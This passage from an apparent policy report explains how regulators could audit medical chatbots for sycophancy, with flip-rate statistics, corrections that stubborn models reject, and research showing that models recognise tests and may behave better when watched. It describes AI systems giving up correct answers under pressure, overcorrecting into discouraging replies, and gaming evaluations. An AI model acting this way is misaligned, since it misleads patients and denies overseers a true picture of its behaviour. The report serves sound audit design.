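Easy questions can hide a model's tendency to give pleasing answers. A contrary opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on questions that a model answered differently from run to run than on questions it always answered the same way. A medical audit should therefore include questions that are difficult for the chatbot, as long as doctors agree on the answers.

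A second model can grade the replies, but people should check a sample. Ping and colleagues had a physician and a researcher independently grade 480 replies to check their automatic grader.

### From flips to a pass or a fail

Suppose a chatbot answers 200 of 240 questions correctly at first, then gives up 30 of those answers when the user suggests a wrong one. These are invented figures. The flip rate is 30/200, or 15%. A different set of 200 questions would give a slightly different rate, and a 95% interval shows roughly how much uncertainty this causes:

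15% ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) ≈ 15% ± 5%

The true rate is therefore probably between 10% and 20%. If eight of the 200 answers are also wrong in the control, the suggestion accounts for about 11 of the 15 percentage points.

The rule must also specify who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the limit is 10% and the company must show that its chatbot is below it. A chatbot that flips on 8% of 200 questions would fail, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 12%. It would pass with the same rate on 1,000 questions, because the interval would narrow to about 6.3% to 9.7%. If the regulator had to prove that the chatbot was above the limit, small audits would favour the company.

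An auditor who asks the same 200 questions ten times learns how consistently the chatbot answers them, but learns little about how it would answer other questions, so this is no substitute for asking 2,000 different ones.

An audit that finds no flips in 300 questions doesn't rule out a true flip rate near 1%, because at a rate of 1% the probability of seeing no flips is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If users ask the chatbot 100,000 such questions each day, a 1% rate could mean 1,000 wrong answers a day. Bringing the upper limit on the true rate down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions without a flip, which might be worth the expense for mistakes such as taking two products that both contain acetaminophen.

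### Stopping stubborn models from passing

A chatbot that never changed an answer would have a flip rate of zero, but it would also reject valid corrections from users. The audit therefore also needs to measure how often the chatbot does this. In the invented example, the chatbot got 40 questions wrong at first. If it rejects the correction on ten of them, the rejection rate is 25%, but with so few questions the interval runs from about 12% to 38%.

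Accurate chatbots make few mistakes, so the auditor may have to plant some. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes a test with patient records in which the researchers inserted a wrong answer as if the model had given it, then asked the model to check the record again. With steering against sycophancy switched on, Gemma 3 12B never rejected what the record said in 100 trials, and MedGemma 1.5 4B rejected it twice.

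Training against sycophancy can do much more damage than that. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small open models to keep correct answers under pressure. On fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate fell by 33 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected when given evidence fell by 49 to 54 points. An overseer who counted only flips would have judged the training a success. Training models both to resist pressure and to accept evidence reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

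The correction should include evidence, because a bare "that's wrong" may not be enough to make a model fix an error. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that bare objections made models abandon right answers but did not make them correct wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that such objections can prompt self-correction when the model can reason before answering. An auditor should therefore use the chatbot's normal settings and not require one-word replies.

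In at least some tests, the user should also give the evidence in their own words, as a patient may well do when describing from memory a leaflet they read correctly. All four models in Ma and colleagues' study corrected fewer errors when the user presented a reference note as a personal claim. For Llama 3.1, the share of errors corrected fell from 61% to 54%.

### Models that recognise the audit

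A model might correct mistaken users in tests but agree with them in ordinary conversations, so it would pass the audit and still mislead patients. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar until 2015, when road tests exposed software that reduced emissions only under laboratory conditions. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model could learn to behave this way in training without anyone intending it.

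In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) prove that an average score cannot reveal this gap. They imagine one model that always behaves well in tests and never in ordinary use, and another that behaves well half the time in both. If half the questions look like tests and half like ordinary use, both models score 50%. Adding more questions in the same proportions would not distinguish them, so the auditor has to score the two situations separately.

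The evaluation differential is the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in ordinary use. Suppose a chatbot gives up 5% of its correct answers in an audit with a limit of 10%, but gives in 20 percentage points more often outside tests. The differential is −20 points, and the rate in ordinary use is

5% − (−20%) = 25%

The chatbot has passed the audit even though its real rate is two and a half times the limit. Vishwarupe and colleagues use the same numbers for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims.

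Current models are fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of real conversations and of tests, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google).

Developers report the same problem in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but commented significantly more often on being tested. The improvement may be real, but these findings do not show how much of it carries over to ordinary use. The card also reports slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging or moralising, so the model may sometimes overcorrect.

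Counting a model's remarks about tests will miss some cases in which the model recognizes a test but doesn't say so. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 says that the model has significant awareness of evaluation and does not always express it. In September 2026 OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

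Models can recognise tests of sycophancy. Briefly's *Anthropic's latest AI model can tell when it's being evaluated* quotes a 2025 exchange in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspected it was being tested on whether it would "just validate whatever you say". Newer models are generally better at recognising tests.

A model that recognises a test may not behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests, and another in which models' remarks about being tested had little connection with their behaviour. But Vishwarupe and colleagues describe work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour. None of this work measured whether models are more sycophantic toward patients than toward testers, so a regulator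 would have to measure this directly.

### Testing closer to ordinary use

No available method fully solves the problem, but several reduce it.

| Method | Main advantage | Main cost or weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Realistic conversations | Harder for the model to recognise | Takes experts' time, and the model may still notice |
| Unannounced tests | The company cannot prepare a special version | The overseer needs ordinary accounts and legal permission |
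| Samples of real use | Show what users actually receive | Intrude on privacy and contain few relevant cases |
| Incident reports | Cheap, and can reveal serious harm | Miss satisfied users and cannot give a rate |

A few spelling mistakes are not enough to make a test conversation realistic. People often state a plan instead of asking a question, and this alone can change a model's behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, that found a 24-point gap in sycophancy scores between prompts phrased as questions and other prompts. An auditor could also mix the test conversations with real ones, ask a model to identify the tests, and rewrite any that it identifies correctly. The real and test conversations should come from the same family of models, because models also react to the style of whichever model wrote the replies.

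Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit procedure called TRACE, in which the auditor gives a model the same tasks in test-like and ordinary-looking settings and scores both by the same rule. The auditor then draws only the conclusions that the results support. For example, the auditor might report that a chatbot abandoned 4% of correct answers in exam-style questions and 11% in realistic conversations, rather than call it safe. If the auditor cannot build a convincing ordinary setting, they should report that behaviour in ordinary use is undetermined. Reporting results this way would make the audit more honest, but a model could still recognise both settings as tests.

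In an unannounced test, the auditor opens ordinary accounts and spreads the questions over several weeks so that the company does not notice an unusual burst of medical questions. This protects against a company that gives auditors a better version of the model, but not against a model that recognises the questions. Used questions also lose their value if the company later trains on the conversations, so the auditor needs a steady supply of new ones.

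To measure ordinary use directly, an overseer could require the company to sample real conversations. The company would remove names and other identifying details, doctors would grade the sample on the company's systems, and only totals would be shared outside the company. This could still expose a patient, since a rare disease and a home town may be enough to identify someone. Relevant conversations may also be scarce. If one conversation in 500 contained a mistaken medical belief, someone would have to screen about 150,000 to find 300.

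Real conversations have no neutral version for comparison, but the company can create one by removing the user's opinion and asking the model the question again. This turns the sample into the paired test described above, using mistakes that real users made. OpenAI already does something related to forecast misbehaviour. Its GPT-6 Astra card includes a simulation based on internal coding traffic.

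Auditors can use incident reports to find questions they have missed. Georgetown Law proposes public incident logs, complaint statistics and published response times, such as 24 hours for the most dangerous replies. A rise in reports may only mean that more people know how to complain, so an overseer should not treat the number of reports as a measure of sycophancy.

An overseer needs to repeat all of these checks after release, since a company can change an online model without telling anyone. Ping and colleagues tested only downloadable models partly for this reason. A practical system might require the full paired audit before each major update and smaller unannounced audits between updates, with the exact version and date in each report. This would cost far more than certifying a model once, so it would make sense to start with the most widely used chatbots.

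### Existing tests and who uses them

Researchers have already built many of the tests an auditor would need. Georgetown Law's 2025 list includes Anthropic's sycophancy questions, the tests by Sharma and colleagues, SycEval, DarkBench for manipulative design and GlazeBench for flattery. The medical-advice question sets by Ping and colleagues and by Joy and Farhan are closer to what a health regulator needs. But companies can train their models on published questions, so an auditor should copy the methods and write new questions.

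Developers also run health tests themselves. The table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists HealthBench, MentalHealthBench and tests with simulated users in mental health conversations. A high score on a general health test does not rule out sycophancy.

The UK AI Security Institute comes closest to an official tester. It took part in outside testing of GPT-6 Astra, and two of its researchers helped write *EvalDetectBench*. But it is not a regulator and cannot keep a model off the market. It is unclear whether any regulator uses a sycophancy test when enforcing the law. New York's attorney general could write a paired test into the regulations on flattery.
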